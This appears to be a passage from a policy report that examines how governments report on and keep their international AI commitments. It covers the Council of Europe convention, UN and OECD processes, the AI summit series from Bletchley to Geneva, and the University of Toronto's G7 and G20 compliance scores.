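| Conference adopts its rules of procedure | April 2028 |
| First parties submit their first reports | April 2029 |

The real dates will probably be later. At a committee meeting in April 2026, Moldova, Canada and Israel described efforts to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). Switzerland's path to ratification was still being discussed at a conference in September, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

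The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which met in April, looks after the convention until the Conference exists. CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies* describes the committee's task as monitoring, supporting and promoting signatures and ratifications. CDNET therefore tracks which states join, but does not yet track how they treat people affected by AI. The explanatory report strongly encourages parties to invite states that have only signed to share information, and statements like Canada's in April are the nearest thing to this so far.

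CDNET works under stricter terms than any of the governments it serves. Its terms of reference from the Council of Europe set a deadline for each piece of work. The committee had to produce two pieces of guidance on assessing AI's risks to human rights by 31 December 2026, and it adopted both in October.

### What the UN asks of governments

The UN does not require national progress reports for any of its AI processes, including the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the scientific panel and the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

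The Dialogue had a suitable audience for such reports. More than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, attended its first session on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's account of the co-chairs' summary. At an event immediately after the session, the co-chairs discussed a lower figure of 2,200 participants, from over 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The co-chairs' published summary is the better source for attendance.

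UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, saw views converging:

- AI holds promise for development but also carries risks, and countries need the capacity to use it well as well as access to it.
- Countries remain divided by their infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, and closing these gaps takes sustained investment and cooperation.
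- Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, and protecting children matters in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and existing initiatives should become more coherent.

Few governments would object to any of these points, but none gives a particular government a task. The point about coherence comes closest to addressing the problem of scattered records, but no one is responsible for it and it has no deadline. At the July event, the co-chairs acknowledged that they still had to turn the session's momentum into "institutional follow-through" before the Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Participants wanted more openness about how the organisers choose the Dialogue's agenda and inputs, and concrete commitments that governments could work on between sessions. Ministers could still use the New York session to report voluntarily on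 what their governments have done since Geneva.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports each year on the evidence about AI. It might conclude that governments tend to train too few officials, but it has no mandate to check whether Canada trained the number it promised.

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 and will review it in 2027, based on a progress report by the UN Secretary-General. He relies on governments for his budget and much of his information, so he has little incentive to single out those that have done badly. The Compact also covers internet access, data governance and online safety, so the report could easily limit a government's record on AI to a single sentence or a passing example.

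### The channels compared

| | UNESCO Recommendation | OECD AI Principles | Council of Europe convention | UN Global Dialogue | Global Digital Compact review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must each state report? | Yes | No | Yes, once in force | No | No |
| Who writes the report? | Member states | An OECD committee | Each party | The two co-chairs | UN Secretary-General |
| On what? | Action taken on the Recommendation | Use of the Principles and their continued relevance | Activities to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies | The discussion | Progress on the whole Compact |
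| How often? | When the General Conference decides | First full review after five years | Within two years of joining, then periodically | After each session | For the 2027 review |
| To whom? | General Conference | OECD Council | Conference of the Parties | UN members and the public | UN members |
| Who checks? | No independent body | OECD analysts can revise database entries | Other parties, plus an oversight body in each country | Nobody | UN members |
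| What follows a bad or missing report? | No penalty | No penalty | At most, non-binding recommendations | No state report to miss | No state report to miss |
| How many states have reported? | Unclear | Database covers over 80 jurisdictions and organisations | None, as no report is due | None required | None required |

Two of the five channels require governments to report. UNESCO's covers nearly every country but does not lead to judgements of individual countries that their governments would need to worry about. The Council of Europe's could lead to such judgements, but it currently covers no government. The OECD probably has the best information of the five, thanks to its own analysts' work and to governments that like to publicise their policies.

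### What Canada owes

Canada takes part in all of these processes, so it is a fair test of what they add up to. As of December 2026, it owes the following:

- **UNESCO:** a report on what it has done about the Recommendation, whenever the General Conference calls for one. A readiness assessment is optional.
- **OECD:** general cooperation. Members agreed in the organisation's founding convention to supply the information it needs for its work, but Canada has no date by which it must report on the AI Principles.
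- **Council of Europe:** nothing yet. Canada signed the convention in February 2025 but has not ratified it. If it does, and the convention enters into force, it will have to report within two years, name an independent oversight body and, as a non-member of the Council of Europe, help to pay for the Conference.
- **United Nations:** no national report on AI to the Dialogue, the panel or the Compact review.

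The subjects that governments report on overlap heavily. PACE has compared the OECD's and the Council of Europe's AI texts, and both deal with trustworthy AI in much the same terms. UNESCO's text also covers transparency, fairness and human rights. Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to assess the impact of an automated system before they use it to make decisions about people. An official could report the directive to UNESCO under transparency, to the OECD under accountability and to the Council of Europe under risk management. All three entries would be correct, but the official could write them without finding out how many departments follow the directive.

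Article 24 of the convention, for example, calls for details of "activities undertaken", which include issuing a directive. A report could describe the directive but omit the number of systems that departments put into use without an assessment and the number of people who successfully challenged a decision.

Canada could also leave out its largest setback, because a list of measures in force need not include a failed bill or explain whether anything will replace it. The government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated high-impact AI systems, died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. Five weeks later, Canada signed the Council of Europe's convention.

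Canada's reports could omit some of the most sensitive uses of AI because its provinces run the hospitals and schools. The convention lets a federal state reserve the right to accept only obligations that fit the division of powers between its central and regional governments. If Canada did this, the federal government would have to inform the provinces of the provisions in their area "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. It could truthfully report that it had done so even if nobody reported on the software that an Ontario hospital uses to decide which patients to see first.

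None of these bodies requires Canada to list the commitments it has made elsewhere. A UNESCO report covers UNESCO's Recommendation, and a Council of Europe report will cover the convention, so neither has to include the several AI commitments Canada has made as a member of the G7. Canadian MPs can ask about all of these commitments at once, but they would first have to compile the list themselves.

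### What an index can add

Researchers can measure what governments do without waiting for them to report. The best-known attempt to do this for AI is the Global Index on Responsible AI, from the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in South Africa. The index first appeared in 2024 and has a 2026 edition. For the first edition, researchers asked the same questions about 138 countries and jurisdictions, covering 19 themes such as children's rights and labour protection. They separately recorded the rules governments had adopted, the actions they had taken, and the work of companies, universities and civil society.

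An index scored by independent researchers makes up for several weaknesses of official reporting. A country that ignores UNESCO's request still gets a score, and every country is measured by the same definitions. Scoring rules separately from actions also helps to expose governments that publish frameworks and then do little with them. The researchers can record that Canada's AI bill failed, whether or not the Canadian government would have reported it.

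The OECD (2026) says its OECD.AI Index uses existing and new indicators to measure national AI capabilities and track progress in carrying out the AI Principles. Because the index combines both in one composite, a rich country's strong scores for computing power and researchers could hide weak progress on, say, transparency, unless readers look at the separate components. The OECD also answers to the governments it measures, so the index is not a fully external assessment.

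Neither index can show whether a government kept its promises, because each scores countries on its own criteria. If one country promised one AI testing laboratory and opened it, while another promised ten and opened three, the second would rank higher on any count of laboratories, even though only the first kept its promise. To measure whether governments keep their promises, researchers would need a list of commitments with numbers and dates.

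Indices also rely heavily on public documents, so a government that publishes everything it plans may rank higher than one that runs a good programme but publishes little about it. A ministry that wants a higher rank can publish another framework more cheaply than it can inspect a hospital's software. The evidence can also be out of date, because AI policy can change a good deal in a few months. Researchers stopped collecting evidence for the first Global Index in November 2023, about seven months before publication.

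An index can therefore supply the common format and some of the independent checking that official channels lack, but it cannot oblige anyone to explain a result. A minister can dismiss or ignore a low score for labour protection, but this is harder if a member of parliament asks her what she intends to do about it.

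## What happened to the promises governments made at AI summits

Governments do not have to report on the promises they make at AI summits, so anyone checking a promise has to compare its wording with whatever ministries, institutes and researchers published afterwards. Governments delivered a scientific report on time and built a network of AI institutes, but they appear to have missed their own deadline for proposals on the most severe risks. At the most recent summit, in New Delhi, they promised hardly anything that a reviewer could check.

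### How promises pass from one host to the next

The series has no charter and no permanent staff, so each host largely decides what its summit is about.

| Summit | Main themes | Governments behind the text | Months since the last summit |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of the most advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 7 |
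| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, culture, trust and global governance | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | 9 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Seven "chakras", or pillars, from skills to energy use | 90 countries and the EU | 12 |
| Geneva, June 2027 | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | – | 16 |

By the Paris summit, the safety work that had dominated Bletchley was one part of the track on trust. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wrote in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a few weeks beforehand, that the wider agenda could bring in new countries and subjects but might also dilute the original focus. It seems to have done both.

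Officials settle most of the wording before any leader arrives. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains the draft that EU delegates received nine days before the New Delhi declaration. Governments endorsed it almost word for word, and its closing sentence on follow-up did not change.

The signatories also change from one summit to the next, and can differ between texts at the same summit. China signed at Bletchley, signed neither Seoul text although its officials attended, and signed again in Paris. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul, refused to sign in Paris, and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. At Seoul, leaders agreed one text on the first day and a much larger group of ministers agreed another on the second, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science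 and Resources.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes the secretariat as ad hoc. The host government's team organises each summit and the next host assembles a new team, so the people who know what the last summit's text meant do not carry over to the next summit.

Hosts also often have little notice. Three weeks before the Paris summit, nobody had announced the next host. Switzerland's turn became official only in New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates said it would co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, but *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) still described this as unconfirmed in March 2026. By July, Velasco and Schuler's group treated the hosts as settled through 2028. When the next host is unknown, even a willing government can't easily say where it will report on a promise.

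In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider says that the Geneva summit will build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits. This stated intention does not include a commitment to check which of those outcomes have materialized.

### The scientific report

At Bletchley, governments launched a process for independent experts to summarise the evidence on advanced AI and its risks. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the writing of the report. Britain's science ministry and its AI Safety Institute published an interim version in May 2024, a few days before the AI Seoul Summit. Ministers resolved in the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) to work together on future reports, and looked forward to the final version of this one before the Paris summit.

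The International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, a few weeks early, backed by 30 countries, the UN and the EU, according to *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025), a paper from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before governments met in New Delhi.

No summit promise is easier to check, since anyone can download the report and look at the date. Governments' use of the report is harder to check. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU said they intended to draw on such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate", but nobody asked them to record where they had done so. An outsider could not tell whether a ministry had rewritten its AI strategy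 because of the report or left it unread.

Governments kept the part of their promise that called for a report, but the report's effect on policy is unknown. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention the report.

### The institutes and their network

Supporters of the AI summits mention national AI safety institutes more often than any other achievement. The first institutes date from around the time of the Bletchley summit, and by the Seoul summit the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed Britain in setting one up, according to the UK government. It is doubtful how much the Bletchley summit had to do with Britain's institute. Britain put £100 million into an AI taskforce in April 2023, before it had announced a summit, and turned the taskforce into the institute that November. The summit gave the institute a high-profile launch and probably encouraged other countries to create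 their own.

The summits had more influence on the network that links the institutes. At Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They set no date and didn't say who would run it. Even so, the institutes first met in San Francisco six months later and agreed to work on research, testing, guidance, and the sharing of information and tools. Nine of the eleven signatories are members today. The other two, Germany and Italy, take part only through the EU's membership, and Kenya joined without having signed.

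In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members announced that they had dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the network has continued its work and published a document on best practice in evaluation.

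Whether the members kept the Seoul promise or quietly replaced it depends on what the institutes choose to evaluate, and no organization is responsible for checking. There is a reasonable case that little has changed, because the institutes spent much of their time evaluating models under the old name too. But the signatories wanted a network for the science of AI *safety*, and an evaluation can measure something else, such as how accurately a model translates Korean.

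Other parts of the undertaking are even harder to follow from outside. The ministers at Seoul planned to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. The best-practice document is some evidence of collaboration on guidance. The institutes may have shared datasets without telling anyone else, and there may be good security reasons for keeping this private. The signatories of the Statement of Intent also said they meant to "report progress", but did not say to whom. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues were still asking the network to commit to more regular public reporting.

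### Thresholds for severe risk

A threshold here is a point fixed in advance at which a developer or government must take further action, such as adding safeguards or halting a release. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU set out plans to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the level at which an AI model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They already had two kinds of capability in mind: helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They set a soft deadline, stating "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

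Other accounts worded the promise more strongly than the ministers had. The ministers wrote of a plan and an ambition. On the same day, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". A few months later, the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* said 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds". (The companies had made separate commitments at Seoul.) A reviewer who used the OECD's wording would have to record a plain failure. It is difficult for a government to fail by the ministers' wording, because it can have an ambition and do some work towards it without achieving anything.

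Some follow-up work took place between August and October 2024, when the OECD and researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford ran a public consultation and a survey of experts. They invited 379 people to take the survey, and 166 did. The researchers presented early results to an OECD expert group, whose meeting summary is in OECD (2025), and published the full results in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit.

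*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that experts broadly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, that governments should be able to enforce it, and that neither companies nor governments should set it alone. Experts disagreed about how much weight to give to the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but also easy to game, and is at best a rough proxy for danger. They also reached no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold. Schuett and colleagues wrote that the answer to the central question, which thresholds would be appropriate, "remains unclear".

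The paper is cautious about what its survey shows. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and the paper acknowledges that the questions may have suggested to respondents that they are.

At the Paris summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from AI companies, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries. Some pointed out that AI models are too new and general-purpose for thresholds based on probabilities, as in aviation, and that there is little data on past incidents. Others answered that nuclear power had also been new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* ends with open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold. The meeting sounds worthwhile, but it was a discussion among experts, and the ministers had wanted proposals for governments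 to consider.

As far as public evidence shows, the proposals did not appear by that date. Other thresholds were set elsewhere. The EU had already written one into its AI Act, based on training compute, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, contained another. Several developers have also published their own capability thresholds. These were all set without the Seoul ministers, and none is the shared threshold that the British government had announced.

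Part of the trouble was again the problem of many hands, this time with 28 signatories rather than a few agencies. They all shared the task, and the ministers named no lead government. The OECD did most of the visible work but had no authority over the result, and ten of the 27 countries, including India, Kenya and Singapore, were not OECD members.

Attention to the promise also faded quickly. When Dennis and colleagues listed the initiatives that most needed a progress update in Paris, they chose the companies' safety frameworks, the scientific report and the network of institutes. They left out the governments' work on thresholds, although one of the group, Robert Trager, had helped to present the survey two months earlier. Bello did address the promise, urging the French hosts to make sure that the OECD's work fed into the EU's code of practice for AI developers. By February 2026 the promise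 had dropped out of the summit texts. All of the 27 countries except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which mentions neither thresholds nor the two dangerous capabilities that their ministers had singled out.

### What governments promised in New Delhi

The official text of the declaration, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), now lists 92 endorsers, four more than at the close of the summit. They are 90 countries, the EU and the UN's fund for agricultural development.

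In much of the text, governments "take note" of a charter on wider access to AI, a platform for copying successful uses of the technology, a network of scientific institutions, and a playbook on training workers. They recognise some other initiatives. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and sets no deadlines.

The summit's declaration addresses follow-up in its last sentence, where governments "look forward to continued cooperation for translating these aspirations into concrete actions" under the summit's three "sutras". The declaration doesn't list the sutras, which are people, planet and progress, because the rest of it follows the seven chakras. The sentence doesn't specify who will report on these actions, by what date, or who will review them.

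DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the declaration for lacking accountability mechanisms and for omitting the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue, then only months from its first session. It also partly defends the declaration, arguing that earlier summits did not produce binding standards either and that their value lay in practical results such as Britain's institute. That is a fair standard, but it requires a practical result, and the declaration gives little help in finding one. The charter and the playbooks may turn out to be useful, but the governments did not assign anyone to count the countries that used them, which would be necessary to find out.

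The easiest promise to check that week was Switzerland's offer to host another summit. Three weeks before the declaration, the Swiss government announced in *AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026) that a named ministry had finished its preparations, in close collaboration with India, and that funding was secured. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, then told leaders in New Delhi that his country was ready to host (Swissinfo, 2026).

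Switzerland has so far kept to its commitment to host the next AI summit. In August the government settled the theme and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its objectives, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) put the expected cost at nearly six million francs. The summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. If it does not open as planned, the public, including Swiss taxpayers, will know whom to hold responsible.

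A promise to hold another summit is modest, but it matters somewhat because the next summit gives earlier promises a natural deadline that they would otherwise lack.

### Whether the summits made the difference

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for the summits. It argues that meeting regularly, without any formal structure, created a rhythm that "keeps stakeholders accountable". A minister who will face the same colleagues in a few months has a reason to bring something to show them. The paper credits the first two summits with the scientific report, the institutes and the companies' safety commitments, which were due to be presented in Paris. It also says the summits gave safety teams inside AI companies more influence and gave the drafters of the EU's code of practice something to build on.

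These writers know the summits from close up, which makes their assessment less independent. Bengio, who led the scientific report, co-wrote with 29 others a memo that counts the report as a success, and representatives of earlier hosts contributed at a workshop. The writers were also working in January 2025, after two summits on a fairly narrow subject, both run by governments with expertise in it. They warned that later hosts might have less expertise.

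The Seoul ministers' statement provides a rough test of whether regular summits are enough to make governments keep their promises. In consecutive paragraphs, the ministers endorsed a scientific report and proposals for thresholds, with the same summit as the target date for both. Only the report was delivered, which suggests that regular summits are not enough.

One obvious difference is that the report had a chair and a British institute responsible for it. Setting a threshold is also harder, because governments have to resolve their disagreements to do it, while scientists writing a report can simply record theirs. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

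| Promise | Owner | Money | Date | Would it have happened without a summit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific report | Bengio's team, with British staff | British government | Before Paris | Perhaps, but later |
| Britain's institute | British government | £100 million to begin with | None | Very probably |
| Network of institutes | Shared; Britain coordinates since 2025 | Members' own budgets | None | Less likely, or with fewer members |
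| Shared thresholds | 27 countries and the EU jointly | None announced | Before Paris | No shared threshold either way |
| Geneva summit | Swiss government | About 6 million francs | June 2027 | Does not apply |

The network of institutes began without an owner, a budget or a date and exists anyway, which is some evidence against the view that a promise needs all three. Its member institutes already employed staff and had obvious reasons to talk to one another. A date seems to matter least of the three, since the report and the thresholds both had one and the network did not. Money that a government has already committed looks like a better predictor of whether a promise is kept. It also makes the summit's own contribution harder to see, because a government that has paid for something in advance was probably going to do it anyway.

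The last column is necessarily guesswork. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel, so governments would probably have ended up with some international assessment of AI without Bletchley, though it would have come two years later. That is a long delay when AI changes so fast, and the summit series deserves credit for producing an assessment sooner.

Any pressure that regular summits created has probably weakened too, because the gap between them has grown every time, from under seven months between Bletchley and Seoul to 16 between New Delhi and Geneva. Dennis and colleagues thought that an interval of six to nine months might suit the speed of AI progress, but doubted that busy heads of government could keep it up. Long gaps would do less harm if someone tracked what governments delivered between summits, but Hickok and colleagues found that the series has no framework for this.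 They warn that commitments could become "performative" as a result.

Hickok and colleagues work for organisations that want a larger role for civil society at the summits, so they have a stake in finding fault with the present arrangements. But the series' supporters agree with them on this point. Velasco's group, which again included Bengio, wrote in July 2026 that informal structures, host-driven agendas and the ad hoc secretariat were limiting the summits' long-term effect on policy. Many of the same people had been noticeably more favourable 18 months before, when they listed the absence of a formal framework among the strengths.

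## Whether governments carry out G7 and G20 communiqués on AI

Governments carry out most of what they promise about AI in G7 and G20 communiqués, judging by scores from the University of Toronto. Two AI commitments from the 2025 G7 summit scored 88% each, and one from the 2023 G20 summit scored 100%. But the researchers' published evidence shows that some of those promises required little. A government can often earn full marks by continuing an existing programme or attending meetings it would have attended anyway.

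The scores come from two linked teams, the G7 Research Group and the G20 Research Group, whose members include students, scholars and other volunteers. The G7 group has published compliance reports every year since 1996, and its latest is 671 pages long. Its analysts search official documents and news coverage for any action a government took on a commitment between one summit and the next, without waiting for governments to report.

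### How a promise becomes a percentage

Analysts first extract the commitments from a communiqué, following the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A commitment must be a collective promise of future action that is precise enough to measure. The verbs "will" and "pledge" count as commitment language, but "welcome" and "note" do not. The AI summit declaration of February 2026 would yield few commitments under these rules because it often uses the phrase "take note".

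The researchers then choose a sample of commitments and give every member one of three scores for each:

- **+1** for full or nearly full compliance.
- **0** for partial compliance or work in progress. A government also gets 0 if something outside its executive branch, such as a parliament, prevented it from acting.
- **−1** for doing nothing, or for doing the opposite of what it promised.

The members' scores are averaged, and the average is converted from a scale of −1 to +1 to one of 0% to 100% by adding 1 and dividing by 2.

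One of the AI commitments from the 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, was to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized firms. Of the eight members scored, including the EU, six received +1 and two received 0. The average score was therefore 6 ÷ 8 = +0.75, which converts to (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.875, or about 88%. The other AI commitment in the sample, to adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains, also scored 88%, but a different pair of members received 0.

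| Member | Small firms, December 2025 | Small firms, June 2026 | Energy, December 2025 | Energy, June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Canada | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| France | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Germany | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Italy | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| European Union | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.63 | +0.75 |
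| Percentage | 75% | 88% | 81% | 88% |

The December figures are from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2026).

The share of governments that kept the promise was 75%. The compliance score was higher, at 88%, because work in progress earns half marks. If all eight members had started something and finished nothing, the commitment would have scored 50%. The score can also be the same for different results, since it would still have been 88% if seven members had complied fully and the eighth had done nothing.

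### The G7's record

G7 leaders made 148 commitments at their 2025 summit, and *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assesses 20 of them. Average compliance was 80%, down from 92% for the 2024 summit and 96% for the 2023 summit. The report's tables contain 160 scores, one for each member on each commitment. Of these, 106 (66%) are +1, meaning full compliance, 45 are 0 and nine are −1.

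Compliance was higher on technology than on most subjects. The two AI commitments and four others on digital and quantum technology averaged 91%. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets with minimum standards. No member fully complied with it, and France, Germany and Japan each received −1. The method can therefore identify failure when leaders promise a particular product and it doesn't appear.

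The drop from 96% to 80% in two years is harder to interpret, because the researchers assess different promises each time. Excluding just the minerals roadmap would raise the 2025 average to 83%. The averages can't show whether governments became less reliable or the 2025 sample contained promises that were harder to keep.

Figures for technology over a longer period are less reliable. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* reports average compliance of 74% across 22 commitments, slightly below the G7's overall 78%. But it also gives 72% as the lowest score for any summit, with 97% for 2023 and 94% for 2024. An average so close to the minimum is hard to reconcile with scores that high, so the figures for individual summits are probably safer to use.

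### The G20's record

The G20 researchers have scored AI commitments less regularly. Of the three summits below, they assessed an AI commitment at two.

| G20 summit | AI commitment assessed | Members at +1, 0 and −1 | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rome, 2021 | Advance the G20 AI Principles, with attention to small firms and start-ups | 10, 9 and 1 | 73% |
| New Delhi, 2023 | Promote cooperation and further discussions on AI governance | 20, 0 and 0 | 100% |
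| Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | None | – | – |

*2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) assessed 13 of the summit's 174 commitments. The one closest to AI, a promise to work with digital platforms on transparency, scored 79% for compliance, compared with an average of 70% for all 13. *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) gives similar figures for a longer period, 71% for all subjects and 75% for digital ones. The digital figure comes from 19 assessments, none later than the Rome summit.

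The researchers changed what a government had to do to be counted as keeping its AI promises, so the rise in the table between 2021 and 2023 does not show that G20 governments became much better at keeping them.

The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) required members to take "strong action" in each of five areas: research, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. At least some of this action also had to help small firms. Strong action meant concrete steps backed by measures such as funding, legislation or new institutions. Declarations of intent and participation in international discussions were not enough. South Africa received −1, and nine members, including Canada, Germany and South Korea, received 0.

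Two years later, discussion was most of what the G20 had promised.

### How every member scored 100%

In September 2023, G20 leaders meeting in New Delhi agreed to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) scores members on the two parts of this commitment. A member receives +1 for both promoting cooperation and furthering discussions on governance, 0 for only promoting cooperation, and −1 for doing neither.

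The two parts of the test overlap, which makes it easier to pass than it looks. The scoring rules treat discussions about AI governance as a form of international cooperation, so a government that took part in them met both requirements. It did not have to start a new initiative, because "promote" could mean supporting an existing one, and even a verbal reaffirmation could count as action.

The evidence for Argentina covers about a year:

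| Date | What the researchers counted | Who else could claim it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2023 | A seminar on AI and web accessibility, held with a regional telecommunications body | Colombian officials also took part |
| 11–12 October 2023 | A regional conference on AI and digital sovereignty | Nobody, as Argentina was the host |
| 21 March 2024 | A UN General Assembly resolution on trustworthy AI, adopted by consensus | Every UN member |
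| 2 May 2024 | Joining a group of countries that supports the G7's Hiroshima Process for companies | Every country that joined |
| 17 May 2024 | The adoption of the Council of Europe's AI convention | Every country that took part in drafting it |
| 13 June 2024 | A meeting of parliamentarians on AI, co-hosted by Argentina's Chamber of Deputies | The UN forum that co-hosted it |
| 1 July 2024 | A UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, adopted by consensus | Every UN member |
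| 26 July 2024 | A declaration by G20 labour ministers | Every G20 member |
| 13 September 2024 | A declaration by G20 digital ministers | Every G20 member |

None of the nine entries for Argentina is a law, a budget or a new office. Four are UN resolutions and ministers' declarations that every G20 member could also have counted, and those four alone would probably have been enough for a score of +1. Two of the four are the G20's own texts, so Argentina got credit for keeping the G20's promise to hold discussions partly because it belongs to the G20.

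The seminar took place 11 days after the leaders issued their declaration and was the third in a series. Its organisers had almost certainly planned it before the summit.

In their verdict, Raina and Batra wrongly credit Argentina with "drafting and signing" the Council of Europe's convention. Argentina helped to draft the convention but has not signed it. The mistake does not change Argentina's score, because the other evidence was more than enough to support it.

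Australia did considerably more but received the same +1. Among other things, it attended the Bletchley summit, ran a joint project with the United States on AI in intelligence analysis, and discussed AI regulation with the EU. It also got credit for joining the Seoul ministers' statement of May 2024, a new promise in which governments planned to set risk thresholds that they appear not to have delivered on time.

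The 100% score is correct as a measure of whether governments kept their promise, but it shows very little about whether anyone governs AI better than before. The leaders promised discussions, and the discussions took place. The Global Governance Program states that it measures compliance with the precise commitment, not with what others might think necessary to solve the problem, so Toronto's researchers would have been wrong to mark governments down for failing to do something they never promised.

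### Which promises get scored

The researchers scored only two of the AI commitments the G7 made at the 2025 Kananaskis summit. Scott counts a record 70 commitments on technology at that summit, just over 67% of them (about 47) on AI. The scores for leaders' summits also leave out ministers' commitments. According to the G7 Research Group, industry, technology and digital ministers made 31 commitments on AI at a single meeting in March 2024.

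Toronto's researchers choose a small sample of commitments that are important, reflect the host's priorities and cover the whole agenda. They can then consider whether governments could comply within a year, whether reliable information is available and whether existing scoring guidelines fit. These are sensible ways to save volunteers' time, but the sample is less informative than a random one of the same size could be. The criteria could favour promises that are easy to keep, although nobody can tell by how much without scoring the rest.

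The small-firms commitment shows how the choice of which promise to score can affect how easily compliance can be checked. It comes from the AI Adoption Roadmap that G7 leaders launched at Kananaskis, in which they also promised to publish a common blueprint for AI adoption. Anyone could check that promise by looking for the blueprint. The researchers instead scored the promise to sustain investments, which has no amount, date or stated baseline.

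Even the number of commitments depends partly on judgement. The official compliance report counts 148 at Kananaskis, while Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), who wrote that report, give 150 elsewhere. The difference is trivial, but splitting one sentence into several commitments can change the sample.

The Global Governance Program says it selects commitments systematically and aims for a representative set. It concedes that the chosen commitments may not be the most important on their subject, and that leaders sometimes make their most important decisions in private. The first concession matters for AI because two scores out of about 47 are enough to judge those two commitments, but not the G7's AI policy as a whole.

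### What public evidence leaves out

Analysts give a government −1 if they find no evidence of action after searching everywhere they can. This prevents governments from benefiting from secrecy, but a −1 can mean either that the government did nothing or that it acted without publishing the evidence where the volunteers in Toronto could find it. The Program acknowledges that its information about some members is incomplete and that this probably lowers their scores.

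Publicity has the opposite effect, as it does in the AI indices. For governments with a lot of evidence, the Program tells analysts they may stop once they have shown full compliance, with a minimum of about eight actions. This is practical, but the length of a country's entry therefore does not show how much the country did.

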